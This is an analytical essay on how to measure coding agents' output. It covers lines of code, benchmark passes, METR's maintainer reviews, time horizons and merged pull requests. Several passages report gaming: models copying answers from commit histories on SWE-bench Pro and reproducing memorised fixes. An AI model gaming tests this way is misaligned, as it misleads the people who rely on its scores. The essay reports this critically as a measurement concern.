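Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024, before agents did much of the writing. That would be odd, because Anthropic explains the increase by saying that engineers now direct and review the work instead of typing it. Claude's true share may be well above 80%, some of its lines may be attributed to engineers, or the two figures may cover slightly different code.

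Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because lines measure quantity and not quality. It adds that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI, which is about half of what the line count suggests. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

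*Harness engineering* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a small team at the company that built an internal product over five months under the rule that nobody would write code by hand, so the AI share was 100% by design. The team ended up with about a million lines, including tooling and documentation. For a while, it spent every Friday cleaning up poor code the agents had written. The account shows that such a project is possible, but not how much of OpenAI's other code is written by agents, or whether the product needed a million lines.

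### A compiler of 100,000 lines

People often describe large agent-built programs by their length. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines. They took nearly 2,000 sessions and used about $20,000 worth of tokens.

Those 100,000 lines are a much better sign of achievement than most line counts, because other people had already defined what a C compiler must do. This compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the test suites that Carlini tried. A compiler that did the same in 50,000 lines would have been at least as impressive.

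Carlini also describes the compiler's limits. It relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one step needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs. The programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off. Carlini noticed that the agents often rewrote functions the project already had, and assigned one of them to merge the duplicates. If that agent worked well, it improved the compiler while reducing its line count.

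COCOMO II's nominal estimate is that people would need about 465 person-months to write these 100,000 lines. That figure doesn't measure how much work the agents saved, because a human team might have written a shorter compiler or one that produced faster programs.

### Projects before and after adopting agents

Impressive single projects are also the ones that companies choose to publicize. To find out what usually happens, He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They compared the changes in these projects with changes over the same months in 1,380 similar projects that did not use Cursor. This removes trends that affect all projects alike.

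Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the same method to agents that submit pull requests, with data up to November 2025. They separated 401 projects that showed no sign of earlier AI editor use from 117 that had used an AI editor before their first agent.

Both studies measured quality with SonarQube, which inspects code without running it. It lists possible faults as warnings, some of them false alarms, and gives a complexity score for how hard the code is to follow.

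| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |

\* Not statistically significant.

A manager who looked only at lines added would conclude that agents had not affected the projects in the third column, although the code in those projects had become much harder to follow. Their share of comment lines also rose by 22%. Duplication did not rise significantly in any group, which suggests that copied code is not the main reason for the higher complexity.

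For Cursor, the average gain in lines added came from a short burst. Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months, while the increase in warnings and complexity remained. Part of that increase reflects larger codebases. After allowing for growth in size, He and colleagues still estimated that adopting Cursor raised complexity by 9%.

They also found that projects with more warnings and higher complexity added fewer lines in the following month, and they interpret this as technical debt slowing the developers down. That is plausible, but they measure speed by counting lines, so a team that spent a month simplifying its code and deleting duplicates would appear to have slowed down.

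The third column is the least certain. It draws on only 117 projects and 73 comparison projects, so the estimate for lines added is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a third. Complexity in this group had already started to climb two months before the first agent's pull request, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu call these early differences concerning. The models in both studies are also older than those in use today. Anthropic's staff had the impression that Claude's code was somewhat worse than their own in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

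### How long the lines last

If agents write a lot of poor or unnecessary code, projects may change or delete it soon after merging it. Popescu and colleagues took 1,560 commits from merged pull requests for each of five agents and for people, and checked how many still had all their added lines three days, one week and three weeks later. People's commits kept all their added lines more often than any agent's, but the differences were small.

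Large changes are more likely to fail this test, because a single edited line is enough. Suppose every line has a 1% chance of being edited within three weeks, whoever wrote it. A 60-line change would then remain unedited about 55% of the time, and a 376-line change only 2%. Agents' commits could therefore do worse on this test even if each of their lines were just as durable.

Xia and Miller avoided the problem by tracking individual lines in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They found no significant difference in how soon agents' and people's lines were changed or removed. But bug fixes and other corrections changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the people's. A line changed during a bug fix may not have contained the bug, but a gap this large is still a reason for concern. People made more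 than half of the bug fixes to agents' code, so they did much of the extra work.

A security scanner also found 1.5 times as many serious weaknesses per line in agents' code. Rates per line make verbose code look better. If both versions of `unpaid_total` contained one fault, the short one would have 50 faults per 100 lines and the long one about 5. To the extent that agents use more lines for the same function, their code would compare worse per function than per line.

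In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues reached a result more favorable to agents. They followed the lines from 1,470 agent and 1,332 human pull requests for at least five months and compared them within the same projects. When every pull request counted equally, projects changed agents' lines at about 83% of the rate for people's lines. The difference was no longer significant when they weighted every line equally, because a few enormous pull requests dominated the total. One pull request supplied 42% of the lines from the coding agent Devin. An agent's monthly line count can depend just as heavily on one unusual change.

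The same researchers then ran 88 versions of the analysis to test how much such results depend on the method. Code from agents that work under closer supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more versions than chance would explain. Devin's code could last longer than human code, less long or about the same, depending on choices that are all defensible. When Rahman and colleagues tested Xia and Miller's finding about corrections on their own data, even that result depended on how they decided which commits were bug fixes.

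These studies show that projects don't quickly throw away most of what agents write. In Xia and Miller's data, about three quarters of agents' lines were still unchanged at the end. But a line's survival is weak evidence that it was worth adding. If the web shop never uses the second copy of `unpaid_total`, nobody has a reason to change it, and it may outlast the code around it.

A better test of maintainability is to have other people work on the code. Borg and colleagues did this in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each extended one of these solutions, chosen at random, without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the first developer had used an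 assistant.

This experiment has the strongest design of any study here, because it assigned code to developers at random. In its first phase, the median completion time was also about 31% shorter for developers who used AI. But the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. It covered a single feature, and a person was in charge of each solution throughout. The repository studies cover months of accumulated changes, in projects where people may have merged agents' work without reading it closely. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed relatively more upkeep in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Borg and colleagues name code bloat as a risk that still needs study.

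### Willison's defense of counting lines

In *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, the software developer Willison (2026) argues that measuring productivity in lines can make sense. Willison says that before agents, an engineer could write 200 lines of finished, working code on an incredibly good day and 50 or 60 on most days. If an agent lets the same engineer produce a thousand debugged lines a day, Willison considers that a meaningful improvement "as long as the code is the same quality", which includes being tested and maintainable.

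The argument is sound but incomplete. There was a physical and mental limit on how much good code a person could write, and a tool that removes that limit makes an important difference. An engineer who used to finish one feature a week and now finishes ten of the same standard will usually have merged more lines, and it would be unreasonable to ignore the increase.

However, somebody has to check that the condition holds. If careful review covers 200 lines an hour, a thousand lines take five hours, or most of the working day. Willison acknowledges that an engineer can produce code a hundred times faster but can't stay on top of a hundred times as much, which is why companies still need teams. The engineer who reports a thousand good lines may therefore have judged them good after only a glance.

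Companies increasingly also use AI to check the work. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, but another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. If both copies miss the same errors, the figure will be too high.

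It is harder to tell whether anybody needed the lines. The long version of `unpaid_total` works, is easy to test and would pass many reviews, so it could count as 19 debugged lines. Padded code is arguably of lower quality, but to show that, somebody has to compare each solution with a shorter one that doesn't exist yet, which a line counter can't do.

Whole features can be unnecessary too. Willison observes that developers often dropped ideas that would have taken a week, whereas an hour's work is much easier to justify. The software then grows in odd directions and becomes harder to reason about. The web shop could add ten well-written, fully tested reports that nobody opens, and every line would meet the quality condition.

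Willison's measure therefore works best when the need is settled in advance and someone other than the agent's user checks the result, as with the C compiler. The line count then gives a rough idea of the size of the job. Anthropic's most persuasive example of useful work does not depend on line counts. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

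## Counting tasks passed on benchmarks

Counting tasks passed on a benchmark avoids two of the main problems with counting lines. Someone has already established that the work was needed, and automatic tests check the result. Padding the code also does not raise the count, because a 5-line fix and a 500-line fix each count as one task passed.

### How a patch becomes a pass

The best-known benchmark for coding agents is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that the benchmark's creators built the tasks from merged pull requests and the issues (reports of faults or requests for changes) that those pull requests resolved. The creators kept only pull requests that also changed the project's tests.

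Suppose the repair of the web shop's order export became such a task. The agent would receive the shop's code from just before the repair, along with the text of the complaint. It would not see the tests or the engineer's original repair, known as the gold patch. After exploring and editing the code, it would submit its own patch. The benchmark's software would apply this patch to the old code and run two sets of tests:

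- *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. One might export five orders and check that five rows come out.
- *Pass-to-pass tests* already pass on the old code and should still pass afterward. One might check that the export has the right column headings.

The agent passes the task only if every test in both sets passes. If it passes 300 of the 500 tasks, its score is 60%.

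A benchmark score depends on both the model and its scaffold. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. A version of DeepSeek's R1 model scored 33% with the tools they used, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Some scaffolds write several patches for each task and submit the most promising one, which costs more and gives a higher score than a user would get from a single attempt.

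### Assumptions behind the pass rate

The number of tasks passed is an imperfect measure of output because tasks are not exactly equal, tests do not capture exactly what the job requires, and a patch that is not fully right can still be useful.

The tasks differ greatly in size. Annotators estimated that 39% of them would take an experienced engineer who knew the code less than 15 minutes, and another 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour. About 8% would take one to four hours, and only three tasks longer. The original repairs changed an average of 5 lines in the first group, 14 in the second and 50 in the third, so the number of lines was somewhat related to effort when people wrote the code.

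The tasks are also mostly bug fixes (87%), and almost half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can fix small, well-described bugs in popular Python projects, but weaker evidence that it can design a new payment system for the web shop.

Tests check only the behavior somebody thought to test. SWE-bench Verified also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. A patch could fix a shop's export, break its invoices and still pass.

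The all-or-nothing rule can fail a good patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original pull request repaired three faults in one function, but the task description mentions only one of them. Agents often repaired that fault correctly and received no credit, because the tests covered all three. The rule also gives full credit to a patch that passes every test, even if nobody would want to maintain its code.

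### Maintainers review the passing patches

In real projects, maintainers decide which changes to accept. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by agents. Two maintained the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. The study used 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from these three projects. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

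The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or an agent had written it. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed automatic tests, and METR asked them not to object if a patch lacked new tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

For the main comparison, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests.

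Maintainers can also be inconsistent or unusually strict. To allow for this, METR included 47 gold patches, which people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. An agent could lose points for the same reasons, so METR divided its acceptance rate by this baseline:

adjusted acceptance = share of the agent's patches accepted ÷ 0.68

An agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Pass rates on the automatic tests need no adjustment because all the gold patches pass those tests.

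Before the adjustment, the agents' acceptance rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below their pass rates. Afterward, the gap was 24.2 points. These gaps imply an average pass rate of about 57.6% and an average acceptance rate of about 22.7%, which rises to about 33.4% when divided by 0.68. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after the adjustment for noise.

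The adjustment is reasonable, but it adds uncertainty that METR's error margins don't include. With only 47 gold patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and the adjusted gap would then be between 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some gold patches from their own projects, which would have raised the baseline and made the agents look worse.

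METR also asked how close each patch was to one the maintainer would merge, and about 85% of the gold patches were at least 80% of the way there. When METR used this lower bar instead of acceptance, the agents' scores were still about half their pass rates, so fussiness over final details does not explain the gap.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap could reflect either higher standards or a stricter reviewer.

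### Why maintainers rejected them

METR gave maintainers three main reasons to choose from for rejecting a patch. The first is poor code quality, which covers verbose code and code that ignores the project's conventions. The second is that the patch breaks other parts of the program. The third and most serious is a failure of core functionality, which means the patch has bugs or does not resolve the issue at all.

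These reasons have different implications for the pass rate. If a patch passes the tests but does not resolve the issue, the tests gave the wrong result. Code quality is a separate requirement that even well-written tests of behavior can't check.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, fewer patches failed the tests and more had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

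A buyer who looked only at passes would have missed that last difference, because Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same number of passing patches in the comparison (60, 61 and 63).

METR does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. METR thinks better prompts and tools could resolve many of the quality complaints. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, and the issues were often years old. The study covers part of one benchmark and a single scaffold. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models.

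The data provide little evidence about whether the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but this result was weakly significant. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR does not appear to have repeated the study with models released in 2026, so the size of the gap for current agents is uncertain. The nearest evidence is in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This shows that models with high scores can still fail to produce acceptable work, but it does not show how many passing patches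 a maintainer would now reject.

### OpenAI gives up two benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained many vague tasks and tests that rejected correct solutions. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers reviewing each task, and OpenAI kept 500. Companies then reported scores on SWE-bench Verified with most major model releases.

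In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the tasks, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, as in the SymPy example. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

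That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if every task outside the audit was sound. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% were invalid. An agent that passed every task except the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the best agents had little room left to raise their scores.

OpenAI also found that some of the answers were in the models' training data. The tasks come from public projects, whose code and release notes are common training material. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 had learned of it from Django's release notes and added it. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three reproduced original fixes or exact wording from some of them.

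Overly strict tests make agents look worse than they are, while remembered answers make them look better. These errors may not cancel out, because the effect of remembered answers depends on what each company used for training. A score could rise by a few points because a model had become better at programming or because it had seen more of the answers.

OpenAI's audit also casts some doubt on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject nearly all patches that fail the tests. METR found few exceptions when it checked, but it checked only 27 issues and did not choose them at random. If the tests wrongly rejected more patches than METR found, the true gap between the pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate would be somewhat smaller.

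As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of them public. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on July 8, 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

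Most of the faults were familiar, such as strict tests and incomplete descriptions. But the engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was tests that checked too little, so an unfinished repair could pass. In the agent-led review, the figure was 4.1%. Agents can also pass tests without doing the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

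Meanwhile, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so at least ten points of the top score would have to come from broken tasks. The model could have passed those by guessing what the tests required, by reproducing a memorized answer, or because the tests checked too little.

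OpenAI did not name another public benchmark to take its place. It called for new ones that experienced developers write specifically to test models, because the tests in a pull request check one particular change and may reject other good solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still describes results on 484 of the 500 tasks, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If two agents score around 80% on either benchmark, a buyer in late 2026 has little reason to prefer the one that is a point ahead.

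### Weighting tasks by human time

The tasks would differ in size even with better tests. A common remedy is to weight each task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it.

Suppose a benchmark has eight tasks that take a person 15 minutes each and two that take four hours each, for a total of ten hours.

| | Short tasks passed | Long tasks passed | Pass rate | Share of human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
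| Agent A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 20% |
| Agent B | 4 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 60% | 90% |

Agent A wins on passes, although agent B completed tasks that would have taken a person more than four times as long.

The weighting would matter for SWE-bench Verified too. If its four groups of tasks take an average of 10 minutes, 30 minutes, two hours and six hours, the tasks of more than an hour would contain more than a third of the human work, though they are only about 9% of the total. An agent could fail all of them and still score 91%.

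METR uses human time differently. Instead of adding up hours, it estimates how long a task can be before an agent becomes unreliable. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. One way to write such a curve is:

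chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

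A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

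Under METR's rules, a thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could divide them up. An agent therefore can't reach a longer time horizon by doing more small jobs, whereas in a count of passes, a hundred small repairs could easily outweigh one large feature.

Time horizons also leave more room for improvement than a percentage, if METR has long enough tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results, with tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about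 a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The human times are also uncertain. METR had engineers fix four issues from SWE-bench Verified that annotators had estimated would take under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Much of the gap between estimated and actual times may come from the engineers' unfamiliarity with the code. The professionals METR times also start each task with little background, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An engineer who had worked on the web shop for years might need 20 minutes for a repair that takes a newcomer two hours. If METR timed such engineers instead, an agent's horizon would look shorter.

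### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers actually give to coding agents. OpenAI grouped these tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The tasks have no hidden tests, and an AI classifier judged whether each one had succeeded.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures that the company published in November, which rely on an updated method:

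| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Grouping tasks by time makes this result much more informative than a single success rate, which could rise simply because researchers gave the agents more short tasks. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. If they learned which four-hour tasks suit an agent and kept the others for themselves, that group's success rate would rise even with the same model.

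Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. Between August and mid-October, agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models. A company that wants an agent to write such code would learn little from the average completion rate.

The November figures count only tasks completed without human help. In the September analysis, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. Counting every success would therefore have more than doubled the agents' score in that group, without showing the time researchers spent helping them.

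The classifier is another source of uncertainty. The September figures left out tasks with unclear outcomes, which would overstate the agents' success rate if those tasks failed more often than the others. An AI judge may also accept work that the researcher later has to redo.

### Size without quality

Weighting by time changes how much a pass is worth, but what passes still depends on the same test or classifier. When METR calculated time horizons from its maintainers' decisions instead of automatic tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8. GPT-5 had a slightly longer horizon than Claude Opus 4 under the tests (39 minutes against 35) but a shorter one under the maintainers' decisions (2 minutes against 4).

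These estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks and METR had to extrapolate. Even so, the overall difference is large enough to matter.

Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, is more optimistic. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports his argument that even a tenfold gap closes fast when capabilities double every three to six months. Going from 8 minutes to 50 takes fewer than three doublings, or about 11 months at four months each. This is a good reason not to judge current agents by the 2026 study. But the argument depends on work acceptable to maintainers improving as fast as work that passes tests, and METR's data were too noisy to show whether it does. If both improve at the same rate, test scores will always be about a year ahead of what maintainers accept.

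Progress may well be slower on tasks for which nobody can write a good test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update included a task in which models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A person might need days to design a good evaluation, but adding those days to an agent's total would make no sense if the agent's evaluation is useless.

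Like the person-months in COCOMO II, human time measures effort, not the value of the result. Fixing the web shop's export might take an engineer ten minutes and save every customer from an incomplete order list. A report that nobody opens might take a week, so weighting by time would give it far more credit than the fix.

The same method can be used outside benchmarks, though usually without anyone timing a person. Epoch AI asked three language models how many hours each of about 7,500 pull requests would have taken a person, and used the median answer as its estimate. Each model was given the pull request's description, a sample of its changes and the number of lines changed in each file. If longer changes lead to higher estimates, an agent that writes 19 lines where 2 would do could still get credit for the 17 extra lines.

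## Counting merged pull requests at work

Companies rarely have hidden tests for the work they give their agents, but they do record which changes they merged. A merged pull request is similar to a benchmark pass on a real task, because somebody wanted the change, automated tests usually ran on it, and a person decided that it belonged in the product. That decision can be stricter than the tests. METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed automated tests.

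### What has to be true of a merge

Counting merges measures good changes only if the person who accepts a change is independent of the person who gets credit for it. If an engineer at the web shop asks an agent to repair the order export and then merges the code without showing it to anyone, the merge reflects only that engineer's opinion of work they requested themselves.

The standard for accepting changes also has to stay the same. If a team approves code this year that it would have sent back last year, its merge count goes up even though its work has not improved.

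Pull requests have to be of similar size too, since each adds one to the count whether it is small or large. Even mistakes can raise the total. If an agent adds a discount feature that breaks the export, and repairs the export the next day, the shop has merged two pull requests, when it would have merged only one if the agent had got the feature right the first time.

It is more reasonable to assume that pull requests are similar in size within a company than between companies. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) argue that each company's customs keep the scope of a pull request fairly stable. Before the experiments they analyzed, developers at Microsoft completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, and those at the consulting firm Accenture completed 0.13. Accenture's developers change software that clients are already using, so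 each pull request goes through several rounds of checks, and the difference doesn't mean that Microsoft's developers did more than six times as much work.

Acceptance also depends on more than the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes, cites a 2014 analysis of 659,501 GitHub pull requests, which found that a contributor's history with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites a 2026 study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge was a poor indicator of the code's quality afterward.

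### Experiments with code completion

The studies with the strongest design predate coding agents. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot before their colleagues. At the time, Copilot offered only code completion.

Cui and colleagues combined the results for 4,867 developers and estimated that using Copilot raised completed pull requests per week by 26%, with a plausible range from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. An earlier experiment at Accenture, which the company abandoned after mass layoffs, suggested a 39% fall, with a very wide margin of error. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

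The paper's abstract describes the result as an increase in "completed tasks", which is more than the data show. Random assignment makes it likely that Copilot caused the increase in pull requests, but it doesn't show whether each one still contained as much work or work of the same quality. The evidence on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%. At Accenture, the success rate of builds, which turn source code into a runnable program, fell by about 17%.

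### Microsoft's rollout of agents

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where use of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI began rising quickly in January 2026. Engineers run both agents by typing instructions in a text window. Other versions of Copilot had been available to them for several years, so the study measures what the new agents added.

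The researchers predicted how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without either agent, based on the output of colleagues who had neither. Between January 5 and April 29, adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with a plausible range from 15% to 34%. As a check, they applied the same method as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect.

The increase was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. But in the open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the gain in lines added disappeared after two months. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that newer tools may explain the difference. The two studies also counted different things, and four months is too short to rule out a slower decline.

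Merges also rose with use. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in their own weeks without one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. This is only an association. An engineer with many small, routine changes to make might both use an agent more and merge more that week.

The comparison between the two agents has a similar problem. Engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, but only 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code, although public comparisons at the time generally favored Claude Code. Copilot CLI may suit Microsoft's way of working better, since Microsoft owns GitHub. Engineers may also have given Claude Code harder work, which would lead them to merge fewer pull requests with it even if it was the better agent. The researchers work for Microsoft, and they acknowledge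 that this may have shaped the study.

In a survey, some engineers described doing work they would otherwise have skipped. One had split a huge test project into five files, an example of "larger changes that I never would have taken on in the past". Such work may well be useful. But as Willison observed, quick work is easier to justify, so the additional merges may be worth less on average than the earlier ones, even if the code is just as good.

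### A company that made merges the target

Goodhart's law is a greater concern when management sets a target for merges. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, officially measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company set no limit on token use, which makes it an unusually favorable case.

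The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. This count includes pull requests that never merged, but the company's own measure rose more, 2.31-fold. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

Some of the increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues measured how each developer's monthly output changed after they first used Cursor or Claude Code, and compared this with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of the tools stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026.

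The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and busy developers may use it more because they have more to do. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. That is reasonable, but the range of possible effects is still wide.

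The benefit also depended on the age of the repository. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that was not statistically significant. A company whose engineers mostly maintain old software should not expect its number of merged pull requests to double.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the monthly cost of Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. By the end, Claude Code tokens cost roughly $19 per pull request, up from less than $2. Some of this increase may reflect developers switching from Cursor, whose cost is not in these figures. Even $19 is little compared with an engineer's pay, so the spending could easily be worthwhile if the company needed the additional changes.

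### Did the engineers game the target?

The median size of a merged pull request rose from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The simplest way to merge twice as many pull requests is to split each one in two, but that would have made them smaller.

Longer hours don't explain much of the increase either. The average developer was active on 15.2 days a month in April 2026, up from 14.1. He and colleagues estimate that the extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

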